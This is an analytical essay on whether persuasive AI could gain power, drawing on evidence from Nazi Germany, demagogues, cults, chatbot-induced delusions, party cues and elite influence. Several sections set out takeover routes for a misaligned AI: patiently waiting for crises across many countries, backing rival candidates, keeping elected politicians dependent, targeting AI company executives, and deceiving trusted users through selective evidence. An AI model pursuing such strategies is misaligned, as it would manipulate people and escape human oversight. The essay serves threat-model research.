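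Early sympathy for Nazi ideas is unlikely to explain why some towns had more clubs than others. Many of the clubs went back to the failed revolution of 1848, whose supporters wanted free speech and a bill of rights. Satyanath and colleagues show that towns that had sent delegates to that revolution's democratic congresses still had more clubs in the 1920s.

Clubs helped the Nazi Party most when it was small and few people knew a member. They made no difference in German states with stable governments, although the party had the same leader and recruitment methods there as elsewhere. This is some of the best evidence that circumstances decided how much Nazi persuasion could achieve.

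### Radio before and after January 1933

Radio offers another comparison, because control of it changed hands while Hitler's abilities stayed the same. From 1929 the government used radio to defend itself and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. Hitler had no access to it until he became chancellor on 30 January 1933. He then spoke on the radio 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

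Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared districts with stronger and weaker radio signals. They estimate that without radio, the Nazis would have won 22.3 percent of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2 percent, and 41.0 percent in March 1933 instead of 43.9 percent. The broadcasts in early 1933 added 2.9 percentage points in five weeks, about a quarter of the party's gain since November 1932, although only about a quarter of households had a radio subscription.

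Both figures are for the whole country and are larger than the gain that Selb and Munzert found near Hitler's speech venues in the 1932 runoff. But they come from extrapolating differences between districts to a Germany without radio. The later figure may also reflect more than persuasion. By March the government was arresting its opponents, and voters who heard Hitler on state radio also learned who now held power, much as Rwandan listeners did from RTLM.

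The effect before 1933 suggests that a hostile broadcaster can hold a demagogue back. It didn't stop Hitler, perhaps because the Nazis had marches, meetings and hundreds of thousands of members to carry their message. If people kept an AI off the main channels, it would need a similar way to reach the public.

### How Hitler became chancellor

Hitler never won a majority in a free election. The Nazis lost votes in November 1932, and by December many observers thought they would never govern. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 because a few conservatives had changed President Hindenburg's mind.

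Hindenburg disliked Hitler and had refused to appoint him chancellor in the summer of 1932, after the Nazis' best election result so far. Hitler's personal charm had therefore failed on the man whose decision mattered most. The former chancellor Franz von Papen was among those who finally persuaded Hindenburg to appoint him. The conservatives expected to control the Nazis within a coalition government.

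They were willing to bargain because it had become very hard to govern without the Nazis. After July 1932 the Nazis and the Communists together held more than half the seats in parliament, so the democratic parties could not form a majority. The Nazis also had a huge force of storm troopers, while the peace treaty after the First World War limited the German army to 100,000 men. According to Satyanath and colleagues, a war game in 1932 suggested that the storm troopers had a good chance of beating the army in a civil war.

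Hitler therefore needed both mass support and, later, a misjudgment by a handful of politicians to take office. His party won over about a third of the voters during an economic disaster, which was a real feat of mass persuasion, whoever deserves the credit. Both the vote and the politicians' decision could easily have gone differently.

Once in office, Hitler used the police against his opponents and banned every other party by the summer of 1933. He gained most of his control over Germans in this period, after he had stopped needing their votes.

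### A demagogue who won nothing

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, shows that a huge audience and an economic disaster are not enough to win power. His radio programme attracted up to 30 million listeners during the 1930s, far more people than ever heard Hitler in person before 1933. Coughlin attacked bankers and later Jews. He supported President Franklin Roosevelt at first, but by the 1936 election he opposed him and backed a third candidate, William Lemke.

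In *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (2021), the economist Tianyi Wang used differences in radio reception to measure Coughlin's influence. Roosevelt did worse in 1936 in counties with more exposure to the programme, especially Catholic ones. Places with more exposure were also more likely to form a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organization. Coughlin could clearly persuade people, but Roosevelt still won 46 of the 48 states and Lemke won about 2 percent of the vote.

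Coughlin's case differs from the Nazis' in too many ways to show which differences mattered. American institutions were probably stronger. The voting system punished small parties, and Roosevelt was a popular president who was visibly trying to help. Coughlin also never ran for office, and his Canadian birth barred him from the presidency. He had nothing like the Nazi party's local branches and storm troopers. He depended on radio stations that other people owned, and new rules from the broadcasters' association helped push him off the air by 1940.

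### A leader whose visits mattered

There is clearer evidence from Turkey that a leader's presence can change what people do. Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the country's first president, travelled widely to promote a new national identity. *Charismatic Leaders and Nation Building* (2020), by the economist Lydia Assouad, compares the names parents gave their children in districts before and after his visits with those in districts he had not visited. After a visit, more parents chose names in "Pure Turkish", a version of the language that the state had stripped of foreign words.

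A child's name is a lasting choice, so it is more convincing evidence of influence than a survey answer. Atatürk's visits had more effect where more people could read, where there were more nationalist associations, and where he met members of the local elite. As with the clubs in Germany, a leader seems to achieve most when people are in place to carry on the work after he leaves.

Atatürk was already the ruler and a war hero when he made these visits. Parents may have admired him or seen an advantage in pleasing the government. His case shows that a charismatic ruler can strengthen a new order, but it is no evidence that charisma can win power for an outsider.

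### Skill, luck and the missing losers

People who doubt that superpersuasion is possible tend to think successful demagogues won power because they happened to suit the circumstances. They point out that famous politicians usually rise to power only once, in one country, whereas a chess champion can beat anyone anywhere. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because hardly any successful leader has tried to start again abroad. A dictator has little reason to, and would first have to learn a new language and culture, a difficulty an AI wouldn't have.

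The stronger argument is that historians mostly study the agitators who won. Suppose a thousand agitators each have an independent one in a thousand chance of seizing a country, and talent makes no difference. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. Biographers would then attribute that person's success to voice and gestures, although the others may have spoken just as well.

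Everyone agrees that talent matters, and Hitler clearly had some. To find out how much it matters, historians would need a list of would-be demagogues, including those who failed, with some measure of how persuasive each was, taken before anyone knew the outcome. No such list seems to exist. Founders of religious sects come closer to providing one, since there have been so many and most stayed obscure.

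The German evidence counts against the idea that a gifted speaker can take over a healthy country by converting whoever listens, since Hitler was free to speak in Bavaria for more than a year before his party's dismal result in 1928. It doesn't show whether a less gifted leader would have won in 1932, because nobody can rerun the Depression with someone else leading the party. Hitler's skill may have been necessary for his later success, even though it was not enough on its own in 1928.

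### Waiting for a crisis

If circumstances matter so much, a persuader could wait for the right ones. Lenin spent years in exile with little influence before the First World War brought down the tsar. A human revolutionary can wait only a few decades, but an AI might be able to wait longer and in many places at once.

If a crisis that would give a demagogue an opening had a 2 percent chance of striking any given country each year, an AI waiting in one country would have a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one in 50 years (1 − 0.98^50). An AI active in 50 countries would have the same chance in a single year, provided crises struck those countries independently.

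A crisis gives a demagogue a chance to win power, but he can still fail, as Coughlin did. If a candidate with the AI's help won in one crisis out of ten, the AI would gain about one country every ten years. It could improve on this by backing several rivals in the same country and helping whichever one pulled ahead. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how small chances add up for an AI that can keep trying after many failures. The process would still be slow unless many crises came together, as they did in the 1930s, or the AI could cause them.

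Patience also carries risks that this calculation leaves out. Each failed attempt gives people a chance to discover what the AI is doing, and its makers may replace it with a newer model long before a crisis comes. Governing one country is also far from a takeover, though it might provide the money, computers and weapons for the next step.

An AI that relied on human candidates would also have to keep control of them after they won. Papen and his allies thought they were using Hitler, but within months he no longer needed them. A politician who owed an election to an AI could likewise switch it off, unless by then the new government could not manage without it.

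## How do cult leaders win followers, and how many?

Hitler asked most of his listeners for a vote, but cult leaders have persuaded people to give up their homes, savings and families, and a few have persuaded followers to kill or to die. Cults are therefore a natural model for how an AI might gain devoted followers by talking to people. Sociologists, who usually call cults "new religious movements", have studied how many people the groups approach and how many they keep.

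### From the first visit to membership

The best data concern the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in South Korea in 1954. Its young Western members, known as "Moonies", raised money on the streets and married in mass ceremonies. By the late 1970s many parents believed the church had brainwashed their children.

The sociologist Eileen Barker investigated this for her 1984 book *The Making of a Moonie*. She had independent funding and a full list of British members, from which she randomly chose people for interviews that usually lasted eight hours or more (Barker 2011). She also lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. According to the data archive BRIN, her questionnaires covered 224 members, 217 people who had attended workshops and 1,621 who had applied to attend them.

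A recruit typically visited a centre, then went to a two-day workshop of lectures and constant friendly attention. The Spectator (1984) reports that members in Liverpool told Barker she had a beautiful nose. The table follows 1,000 people who went to an overnight programme in 1979. Its figures come from a later book by Barker, as quoted in *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’*.

| Stage | People left |
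|---|---|
| Attended an overnight programme | 1,000 |
| Had any further involvement | 100 |
| Joined for more than a week | 80 |
| Were still members two years later | Fewer than 40 |

Most people who visited a centre never attended a workshop. *The Market for Martyrs* (Iannaccone, 2006) reports that fewer than 1 in 200 of all visitors were in the movement two years later. By the mid-1980s, at most 1 in 1,000 of the people who had visited a centre in 1979 were in the movement.

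The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found a similar pattern in the United States. He followed 104 people who began a three-week series of Unification Church workshops. After two days 74 had left, another 21 dropped out later, and 9 joined. Those who left later liked the group and its beliefs about as much as those who joined, but they felt closer to people outside it.

Believers in mind control think these figures are impressive. Nearly 4 percent of Barker's workshop guests were still in the church two years later. Only about 1 percent of the people at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies came forward at his invitation, and they then went home to their jobs. Barker's figure is also about 15 times the persuasion rate implied by Kalla and Broockman's best guess for campaign contact, and the church was asking for far more than a vote.

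But workshop guests had already shown more interest than most people who met a Moonie, and they were not randomly assigned to attend. Some would probably have joined another demanding group if they had never met the Moonies. The joining rate among all visitors to a centre is a better guide to how well the church could recruit people who were merely curious, though even they had chosen to come.

The church therefore stayed small in the West. Barker (2018) estimates in *The Unification Church* that it probably never had more than a few thousand members there during the late 1970s and 1980s, and at most a few hundred in Britain. The church exaggerated its size to look successful, and its opponents did so to make it look dangerous. Leaders set each member a goal of recruiting one person a month. If a group of 100 had met that goal and kept everyone, it would have had about 400,000 members after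 a year (100 × 2^12).

### Friends before beliefs

John Lofland and Rodney Stark began watching the same church in the early 1960s, when it had only a handful of American members. Its missionary, Young Oon Kim, had arrived in Oregon in 1959 and tried without success to win converts through lectures and press releases. Radio advertisements and public meetings also failed after the group moved to San Francisco. Her first three converts were young housewives who lived next door to one another, and one of them had rented her a room. Some of their husbands joined next, then the husbands' friends from work.

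*Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) describes seven conditions for full conversion. The person had to feel lasting distress, look for religious solutions to it, and think of themselves as a seeker. They had to meet the group at a turning point in their life, form a close bond with a member, and have no ties to outsiders that could hold them back. Finally, they had to spend a lot of time with other members, which moved them from merely professing the beliefs to working for the cause.

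The researchers had complete information on only 15 converts, and a model with seven conditions can easily fit so few cases. Greil and Rudy suggest in *What Have We Learned from Process Models* that people may convert in different ways in different kinds of group. The claim about friendship has held up best. Iannaccone reports that scores of later studies, of groups ranging from Catholics to a UFO cult, found that conversion spreads through existing social ties.

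Stark and William Bainbridge later published figures on Mormon missionaries that show how much introductions matter. When missionaries knocked on strangers' doors, about 0.1 percent of contacts led to a conversion. The rate was 8 percent when a Mormon had referred the person and agreed to be named, and about 50 percent when the missionaries met the person in the home of a Mormon friend or relative.

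Friendship explains only part of this 500-fold difference. Mormons probably invite the friends who seem interested, and someone who accepts such an invitation is already partway to joining. But friends also have advantages as persuaders. In *The Martyrs*, a chapter on early Christianity, Stark argues that people trust a friend's account of a religion more than a priest's, because the friend earns nothing by exaggerating. People also give up less by joining when their friends are already members.

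### Why growth through friends is slow

A group that spreads through friendship can grow only as fast as its members make friends with outsiders or recruit the friends they already have. Lonely people are the easiest to befriend, but as Stark explains in *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History*, they rarely lead the group to anyone else. A movement made up of lonely people therefore has to find and befriend each new recruit separately.

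A cult's fast early growth can stall, as the Unification Church's did. The church went from about 20 American converts in mid-1963 to more than 150 by the end of 1964, yet Barker puts its Western membership at only a couple of hundred or so at the end of the decade.

Even very successful religions have taken generations to become large. Stark proposed that early Christianity grew by 40 percent a decade from about 1,000 believers in the year 40. At that rate, it would have had about 29,000 believers after a century (1,000 × 1.4^10) and 6.3 million after 260 years.

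Growth of 40 percent a decade is about 3.4 percent a year, so every 29 Christians needed a net gain of one person a year after births, deaths and departures. Stark chose the rate to match historians' rough estimates for the year 300, so his calculation is not independent evidence of how fast Christianity grew. But the rate is plausible. *Saints Rising* (Books & Culture, 2006) reports that the Mormons averaged 44 percent a decade between 1840 and 1980.

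An AI might avoid some of these delays. It could befriend a million people at once, and it wouldn't need converts to introduce it to their friends if those friends already used it. But a person whose closest tie is to a chatbot may have nobody to recruit, and would lack the community that keeps many people in a religion.

### The Peoples Temple

In the 1950s Jim Jones, a preacher in Indianapolis, founded the group that became the Peoples Temple. He attracted people with a racially mixed congregation, help for the poor and staged faith healings. In the mid-1960s he moved with his most loyal followers to a small town in northern California, and later opened churches in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Unlike most new religions of the time, the Temple recruited many poor and black members, who had good reason to value what it offered.

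Jones asked for more as people became more involved. Members gave a growing share of their income, and some then handed over their houses and moved into communal homes. Elderly members signed over their pension cheques in return for care. Members who had done this could no longer leave without losing their home, their income and most of their friends. Members who broke the rules faced public humiliation and beatings.

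The Temple claimed 20,000 members, but it probably never had more than about 5,000. In 1977, as journalists began to publish former members' accusations, Jones moved to a settlement in the jungle of Guyana, where about 1,000 people eventually lived. Armed guards watched the settlement, Jones's staff kept the residents' passports, and loudspeakers broadcast his version of the news. He had residents rehearse mass suicide several times.

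In November 1978 Congressman Leo Ryan came to investigate, and some residents asked to leave with him. Jones's gunmen killed Ryan and four other people at a nearby airstrip. Within hours, Jones and more than 900 of his followers were dead, most of them from poison. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, notes that nearly 300 of the dead were under 17 and that some of the others may not have been willing. Many adults probably chose to die, but nobody knows how many, and they did so surrounded by guards after watching children die.

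### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara, the founder of Aum Shinrikyo, began by teaching yoga in Tokyo in 1984. His books and magazine articles, which promised supernatural powers, including levitation, appealed to students and graduates. Barker's *New Religious Movements* describes Aum's recruits as disproportionately young and well educated.

Followers started with classes, then paid for increasingly expensive courses and initiations. The most committed became "renunciants", who gave all their property to the group, broke off contact with their families and lived in its communes. They slept and ate little and spent long hours meditating or working. Leaders gave some of them LSD, locked up people who tried to leave and had several killed.

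By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan, including more than 1,000 renunciants, and it claimed many more in Russia. Some members murdered a lawyer who opposed the group, along with his wife and baby son. Others, including trained scientists, made the nerve gas sarin and released it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attacks killed about 20 people and injured thousands.

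Asahara got a doctor in his movement to release poison gas on a train, but he had little influence outside it. When he and 24 followers ran for parliament in 1990, all of them lost badly. Asahara himself got fewer than 2,000 votes in a district with hundreds of thousands of voters.

### Persuasion or captivity?

Jones and Asahara used talk mainly to attract people and to win the first few commitments. By the time they demanded murder or suicide, they also controlled where their followers lived, what money they had and whom they met. It is hard to say how much talk could have achieved by itself at that stage, because neither leader relied on it alone.

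The dispute over "brainwashing" is largely about how cult leaders win followers. Writers first used the word in the 1950s for the methods of Chinese and Korean communists, who tried to change prisoners' beliefs through confinement, hunger, exhaustion and threats. In the 1970s the psychologist Margaret Singer and others applied it to cults. In *The process of brainwashing*, Singer claims that such methods usually give a group "almost limitless control" over people for a time.

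Most sociologists of religion reject the claim that cults brainwash their recruits. Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, treats it as an appealing way to explain why young people joined strange groups without admitting that they had chosen to. According to *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’*, the psychologist Edgar Schein, an expert on the original Chinese programme, judged even that programme a relative failure given the effort that went into it. Barker found that Unification Church guests could sleep, think and leave, and that most left.

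Each side has criticized the other's evidence. Singer's side relied heavily on former members, especially those whom "deprogrammers" had seized and argued out of their faith. These people describe their old group much more harshly than those who left on their own. Some sociologists, meanwhile, attended conferences that the Unification Church paid for. Barker defended attending, and her study was independently funded, which is some protection against bias.

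High dropout rates are strong evidence against an irresistible technique for recruiting strangers, but weaker evidence about the people who stay. The sociologists Benjamin Zablocki and Stephen Kent argue that cults use brainwashing to keep members, not to recruit them. In *Autobiography of a Former Moonie*, Scharff similarly describes a process of "luring and locking", in which a series of small commitments leads to life in an isolated community.

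This narrower claim fits Jonestown and Aum's communes quite well, though much of the "locking" there was ordinary coercion. An AI that could only talk might be able to lure people but would need money, property or human helpers for the rest. Even without these, it could offer company and encourage people to drop friends who disagreed with it.

### People who became devoted to chatbots

Since 2025, doctors and journalists have described people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. None of these people lived in a commune, and as far as anyone knows, no chatbot was trying to recruit them. These cases are the closest thing we have to a test of what conversation with a chatbot can do on its own.

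*DelusionEval* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to delusions, cites a medical case report called "You're Not Crazy". In that case, a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot, which reassured her that she was not crazy. She was also taking prescribed stimulants and had hardly slept, and either could have contributed to her illness.

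*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes a review of 17 possible cases of AI-related delusion, taken from media reports. Some people believed that the AI was conscious or divine, and others fell in love with it. Many had started with everyday uses and drifted into delusion. Journalists tend to report the most dramatic stories, so these cases are weak evidence of what is typical.

A larger survey, *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), analysed 185 accounts of harm, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others. The researchers identified delusions in 102. A belief that the AI was conscious appeared in 46 percent of these, religious beliefs in 18 percent, mystical beliefs in 17 percent and supposed scientific discoveries in 16 percent. The median length of use, where known, was 12 months.

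About 32 percent of the accounts mentioned earlier mental illness, and 6 percent mentioned earlier psychosis. Many people who suffered harm may therefore have had no known history of mental illness, though some accounts may have left it out. Respondents volunteered to describe a harm, so the survey can't measure how common such harm is.

*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) reports the best-known estimate, from OpenAI, that in a given week in 2025 about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15 percent, or 1.2 million, showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

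These numbers, though large, don't show that the chatbot caused anyone's illness. Schizophrenia alone affects about 1 person in 300. If ChatGPT's users resembled everyone else, about 2.7 million of them would have it whether or not they had used a chatbot. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and didn't use it, or check whether new cases of psychosis rose as use spread.

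### A new power over a few people?

These cases suggest that text alone, without a commune or a charismatic voice, can help change a person's life drastically. Some writers on AI risk go further and think they prove that AI can already take control of certain minds. A chatbot is available all night, keeps replying however long the conversation runs, and can give one user more attention than any guru could give a disciple. Earlier generations had delusions about radio and television, but a chatbot can also affirm a user's delusions in its replies.

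The chatbots' agreement with users also makes these cases weak evidence of persuasion. In the usual account, the user brings up an unusual idea and the chatbot affirms and elaborates it. A cult leader has to move followers toward the leader's own goals. Helping one person believe in a new theory of physics and another in messages from a dead brother doesn't show that a chatbot could get both to work for the same cause.

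The common belief that the AI is conscious is more worrying, because it could give many people the same reason to help it. In a milder case, users who showed no sign of delusion have already acted together on behalf of a particular AI. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored it to paying customers within days. Many of them may simply have preferred a familiar product.

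### What an average effect hides

Most experiments on AI persuasion would miss a large effect on a very small share of people. Suppose that talking with an AI makes 1 person in 1,000 completely devoted to its cause, a shift of 100 points on an attitude scale, and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect would be 0.1 points, far too small for an ordinary experiment to detect. An experiment with 1,000 people would have a 37 percent chance of including nobody who responds (0.999^1000).

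An AI that moved everyone by 0.1 points would have the same average effect but gain almost nothing. With a billion users, the AI in the first case would gain a million devotees. The Peoples Temple and Aum Shinrikyo's Japanese branch had only about 15,000 members between them at their peaks. The experiments described earlier also used conversations of a few minutes. The delusions often took months to develop, so even a very large sample might not have shown them.

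Whether a more persuasive AI could win over many more people depends on how susceptibility varies from person to person. Suppose resistance follows a bell curve and today's chatbots strongly affect only the least resistant 0.07 percent, who are about 3.2 standard deviations below the average. An AI that could overcome one more standard deviation of resistance would affect 1.4 percent of people, twenty times as many. Overcoming a second would raise the share to about 12 percent. If resistance does vary this way, the present cases are an early warning that more persuasive AI could affect far more people.

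Cult leaders may be able to win over only people who differ from everyone else in some specific way, such as having an illness or a severe lack of sleep. If so, a better persuader would win over the rest of that group but no one outside it. Research on cults doesn't settle whether this is true. Several of the early converts Lofland and Stark studied had hallucinations before they met the church, but in later psychological tests most cult members were about as healthy as other people. Some clinical psychologists dispute those results.

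Publicity can also make people harder to recruit. Within weeks of the deaths at Jonestown, 98 percent of Americans had heard of them. Soon afterwards, more than a quarter of people surveyed in Washington, DC, disapproved of a cult that the researchers had made up. Barker found that membership of the new religions had levelled off or fallen by the mid-1980s. Governments have reacted quickly to chatbots too. A US Senate committee held a hearing on their harms in September 2025, and state attorneys general warned AI companies about "delusional" outputs that December. But people outside cults could easily avoid them, whereas many people who have read about chatbot delusions still use a chatbot every day.

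## Can persuasion win power without changing many minds?

Few people join cults and campaigns change few votes, but this limits an AI only if it needs much of the public on its side, as the sceptic's first premise holds. An AI might instead tip a close election, or persuade leaders whose followers will copy them or the few people who control something it wants. It might become an adviser that people rely on, or argue where nobody argues back. It could also rely on a small devoted minority, or mobilize people who already agree with it, which AI has proved good at doing.

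### Close elections

In the 2016 American presidential election, Donald Trump narrowly beat Hillary Clinton in three states, and she would have become president if she had won all three. Each voter who switched from Trump to Clinton would have cut his lead by two votes, so she needed just over half his lead in each state to switch.

| State | Trump's lead (votes) | Switches needed | As a share of people who voted |
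|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 10,704 | 5,353 | 1 in 900 |
| Wisconsin | 22,748 | 11,375 | 1 in 260 |
| Pennsylvania | 44,292 | 22,147 | 1 in 280 |

That makes 38,875 people out of about 137 million who voted nationwide. Effects as small as the measured ones could have been enough. On Kalla and Broockman's best guess, campaign contact wins over one voter in 800, so contacting everyone who voted in Michigan would have won Clinton that state, though not the other two. If a fifth of Wisconsin's voters had consulted an AI assistant about the race, the assistant would have had to change the votes of about 2 percent of them for Clinton to win the state.

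But this calculation uses hindsight. Before the election, polls showed Clinton ahead in all three states, so a persuader working for her might have spent its effort elsewhere. Many elections also aren't close. Barack Obama won in 2008 by about 7 percentage points nationally, which is more than any measured form of campaigning could have reversed.

Winning one election also doesn't give anyone lasting control. An American president has to deal with Congress, the courts and the states. Trump's party lost the House of Representatives in 2018, and he lost the presidency two years later. If an AI's help raised one party's chance of winning each presidential election from 50 to 80 percent, its chance of winning five in a row would rise from 3 percent to only 33 percent (0.8^5).

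A winner can sometimes change the rules before the next election. Hugo Chávez won the Venezuelan presidency in 1998, had a new constitution within about a year, and stayed in office until he died in 2013. But he first won with 56 percent of the vote and kept winning elections for years. A president who had barely won would have a weaker claim to rewrite the constitution, and would need support from officials, judges and soldiers to do it.

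### Leaders and their followers

An AI could persuade one party leader and let the leader persuade the public. People often form their own opinions using party cues, which are signals of where a party or its leaders stand.

The political scientist Gabriel Lenz summarizes the evidence from his book *Follow the Leader?* in YouGov's *Informed voters should see psychiatrists*. He used repeated interviews with the same people and found that their views on policy rarely changed their vote. Voters usually chose a candidate for some other reason, such as the state of the economy, and then adopted the candidate's positions. The pattern appeared in American, British, Canadian and Dutch elections.

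Lenz illustrates this with a poll from the 2012 campaign. Among people who wanted abortion to be legal in all cases, 74 percent approved of how Obama was handling the war in Afghanistan, compared with 14 percent of those who wanted it never to be legal. The gap appeared only among the roughly 60 percent who knew where the candidates stood on abortion. Lenz concludes that people were adjusting at least one of the two opinions to fit their candidate.

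One poll isn't enough to support that conclusion, since people who follow politics closely may have picked up a whole set of liberal or conservative views from family and friends. The repeated interviews are better evidence because they show which opinion came first.

Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions, which gave researchers an unusual chance to separate loyalty to a leader from belief in a set of ideas. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) told people about either a liberal or a conservative statement he had really made. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to accept his position in either case. So were people who called themselves conservatives, even when the position was liberal.

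The most convincing study comes from Denmark, where parties actually reversed their positions. For *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021) surveyed the same people five times in 2010 and 2011. The researchers had guessed that the financial crisis would force parties to change course on welfare, so they asked about several possible cuts before any party had proposed them. The governing Liberal Party then backed two of the cuts. It reduced the time people could draw unemployment benefit from four years to two, and the prime minister proposed abolishing a popular early retirement scheme.

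Aarhus University's *When parties change their position, voters follow* reports support on a 0–1 scale, converted here to 0–100. Support for the benefit cut rose from 57 to 71 among voters of the Liberals and of the Danish People's Party, which had also changed sides. Support for ending early retirement rose from 69 to 87 after the prime minister's speech. Other parties' voters kept their opinions. Slothuus and Bisgaard report that people who had opposed the cuts also became more supportive, and that the shifts lasted.

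These shifts of about 15 points are slightly larger than the 12.9 points by which AI moved paid listeners in the contest with champion debaters. The AI had to hold a separate conversation with each listener, while a party can reach all its voters with one announcement. If a quarter of the country supports the party, a 15-point shift among its supporters moves the national average by 3.75 points. To match that, the AI would have to talk to about 29 percent of the country (3.75/12.9).

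Everyday party cues have weaker effects. In *The Effect of Real-News Party Cues*, Skytte took 70 real news articles about political proposals and showed 12,177 Americans versions with and without the parties' positions. The cues mostly had modest effects. A prime minister's reversal gets weeks of coverage, whereas participants saw a party's position only in passing, and many probably knew it already.

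People's own interests and their knowledge of a policy also limit the influence of party cues. In *Party over Pocketbook* (2021), Slothuus and Bisgaard studied people with a major personal stake in a policy. Party cues moved their opinions at least as much as in earlier research, but did not lead them to go against their own interests. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Cognitive Effort and Policy Information* (2026) found that telling people more about a policy weakens the influence of party cues, while getting them to think harder does not.

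A leader who supports a position can also turn people on the other side against it. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) argues that Republicans became more sceptical of climate science partly in reaction to Democratic politicians who supported it. An AI that won over one party's leaders to a position might therefore turn the other party's voters against that position.

Nemčok et al. give a reason to think that followers often wouldn't punish a leader who changed course at an AI's urging. Voters who adopt their party's new position no longer have anything to punish it for, which may explain why researchers have struggled to find an electoral penalty for cutting welfare. The Danish Liberals lost office later in 2011, but their share of the vote hardly changed. Loyalty has limits, though. At a rally in Alabama in 2021, some of Trump's supporters booed when he recommended the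 Covid vaccine.

Handing an AI control of the army or the economy would affect nearly everyone's interests, and rival parties would tell voters so. The Danish study is therefore a poor guide to how voters would respond to such a proposal. An AI would probably get further by having leaders back dull technical measures on which most voters have no opinion, such as a rule on who may inspect data centres.

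### A few powerful people

Some decisions that would help an AI don't involve voters. *slightly super persuasion will do* argues that the heads of AI companies are the most obvious people to target. They tend to expect AI to turn out well and, like anyone else, are biased toward what they helped create. An AI that controlled such a company could hide flaws in the software that the company's models write for customers, gather intelligence on a scale rivaling a national spy agency, and reach almost a billion people through the company's chatbot.

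A commenter on the post imagines a more modest scenario, in which a likeable but not especially intelligent AI gains the affection of several talented people and coordinates their work. They might get it introduced to a politician who normally avoids computers, improve its abilities, or discredit its critics. The AI's main contribution is to help people who would otherwise never have worked together trust each other. The commenter adds that the most useful recruits would be young engineers and security experts, but the people who have announced that they love a chatbot seem to be mostly older.

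The argument about company heads relies on guesses about a few executives' characters, which the usual experiments can't check. Researchers test AI persuasion on ordinary adults, often recruited through survey websites. Chen and colleagues, for instance, recruited 5,267 people from Prolific for their second experiment, on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Ministers, generals and chief executives rarely take paid surveys, and no one seems to have published a similar test on them.

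*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments on less powerful officials, conducted with three lobbyists in two American state legislatures. The experiments found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' public positions. State legislatures are small, so the experiments could have missed a modest effect. The lobbyists also supplied only information, while real influence often comes from friendship, donations or the promise of votes. But an unfamiliar AI writing to a legislator would have little else to offer besides information.

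*The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) reports survey experiments on whether Danish politicians would accept evidence that contradicted their views on schools, road maintenance and rehabilitation after surgery. The title of Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* suggests that the politicians' attitudes tended to outweigh the evidence. The researchers repeated the study with ordinary voters and got largely the same results. This is some reason to think that measurements on the public are a rough guide to politicians too, at least when they read evidence on paper. The study leaves out the staff, lawyers and colleagues who surround a powerful person and can object before anything happens.

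An AI's chance of success depends on how many people have to agree. If it has a 5 percent chance of persuading each of 20 executives and needs only one of them, its chance is 64 percent (1 − 0.95^20). If it needs the consent of four particular executives, the chance falls to 1 in 160,000 (0.05^4). The real chance of persuading all four would be higher, because the first convert could vouch for the AI to the others. But each failed attempt could lead someone to raise the alarm.

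The small average effects in experiments are therefore little evidence about whether this route would work. An AI could need only one unusually susceptible executive, and an average doesn't show how susceptible the most persuadable people are. Requiring several people to approve any dangerous decision would protect a company better than relying on its leader's strength of character. But this protection depends on the approvers judging independently, and they may all be asking the same AI for advice.

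### Advice that people rely on

An AI might not have to win an argument if people were already in the habit of following its advice. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that trusting the AI would usually be in people's interest, because its advice would usually be good, and that a salesman talking a reluctant customer into something is therefore the wrong comparison. The essay considers systems that do every kind of remote work better than humans, and it assumes that they are trying to make people believe something false.

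The essay describes a busy politician whose AI reports that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The politician once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is often absent, and a think tank has reported that the adviser's foreign policy ideas have worked out badly. The politician has also received letters from voters demanding action on an issue the adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks the AI for evidence on the other side, it supplies the weakest it can find. Nearly all of this material came from the AI or passed through it, but to the politician it looks like independent confirmation.

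The AI in the story doesn't need unusual eloquence. It relies on its past record and its control over what the politician reads, and it could deceive mostly by choosing which facts to show. As with the cable channels that left out inconvenient news, checking each fact would not reveal what was missing. According to the essay, an AI could get most people to believe something only slightly outside the range of normal opinion, and probably couldn't convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3.

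Officials have begun to give AI this kind of role. The essay cites US defence secretary Pete Hegseth's announcement in January 2026 that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network, and a senior American general's remark that he and "Chat" had become "really close lately". Barnes, who imagined the companion bot, also described an assistant whose users would have an even chance of coming to trust it more than their friends on questions they couldn't check. They would read its summaries of the news and find it hard to switch to another product.

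However, governments already depend on slanted advice. Military and scientific experts often exaggerate the threats they specialize in, and democracies have survived that. Politicians hear from several experts who disagree, and learn whom to discount. But an AI system could advise thousands of officials at once and write the summaries in which they read what the other experts think, and no human expert does either. How much this difference matters depends on how far officials let a single system do both jobs.

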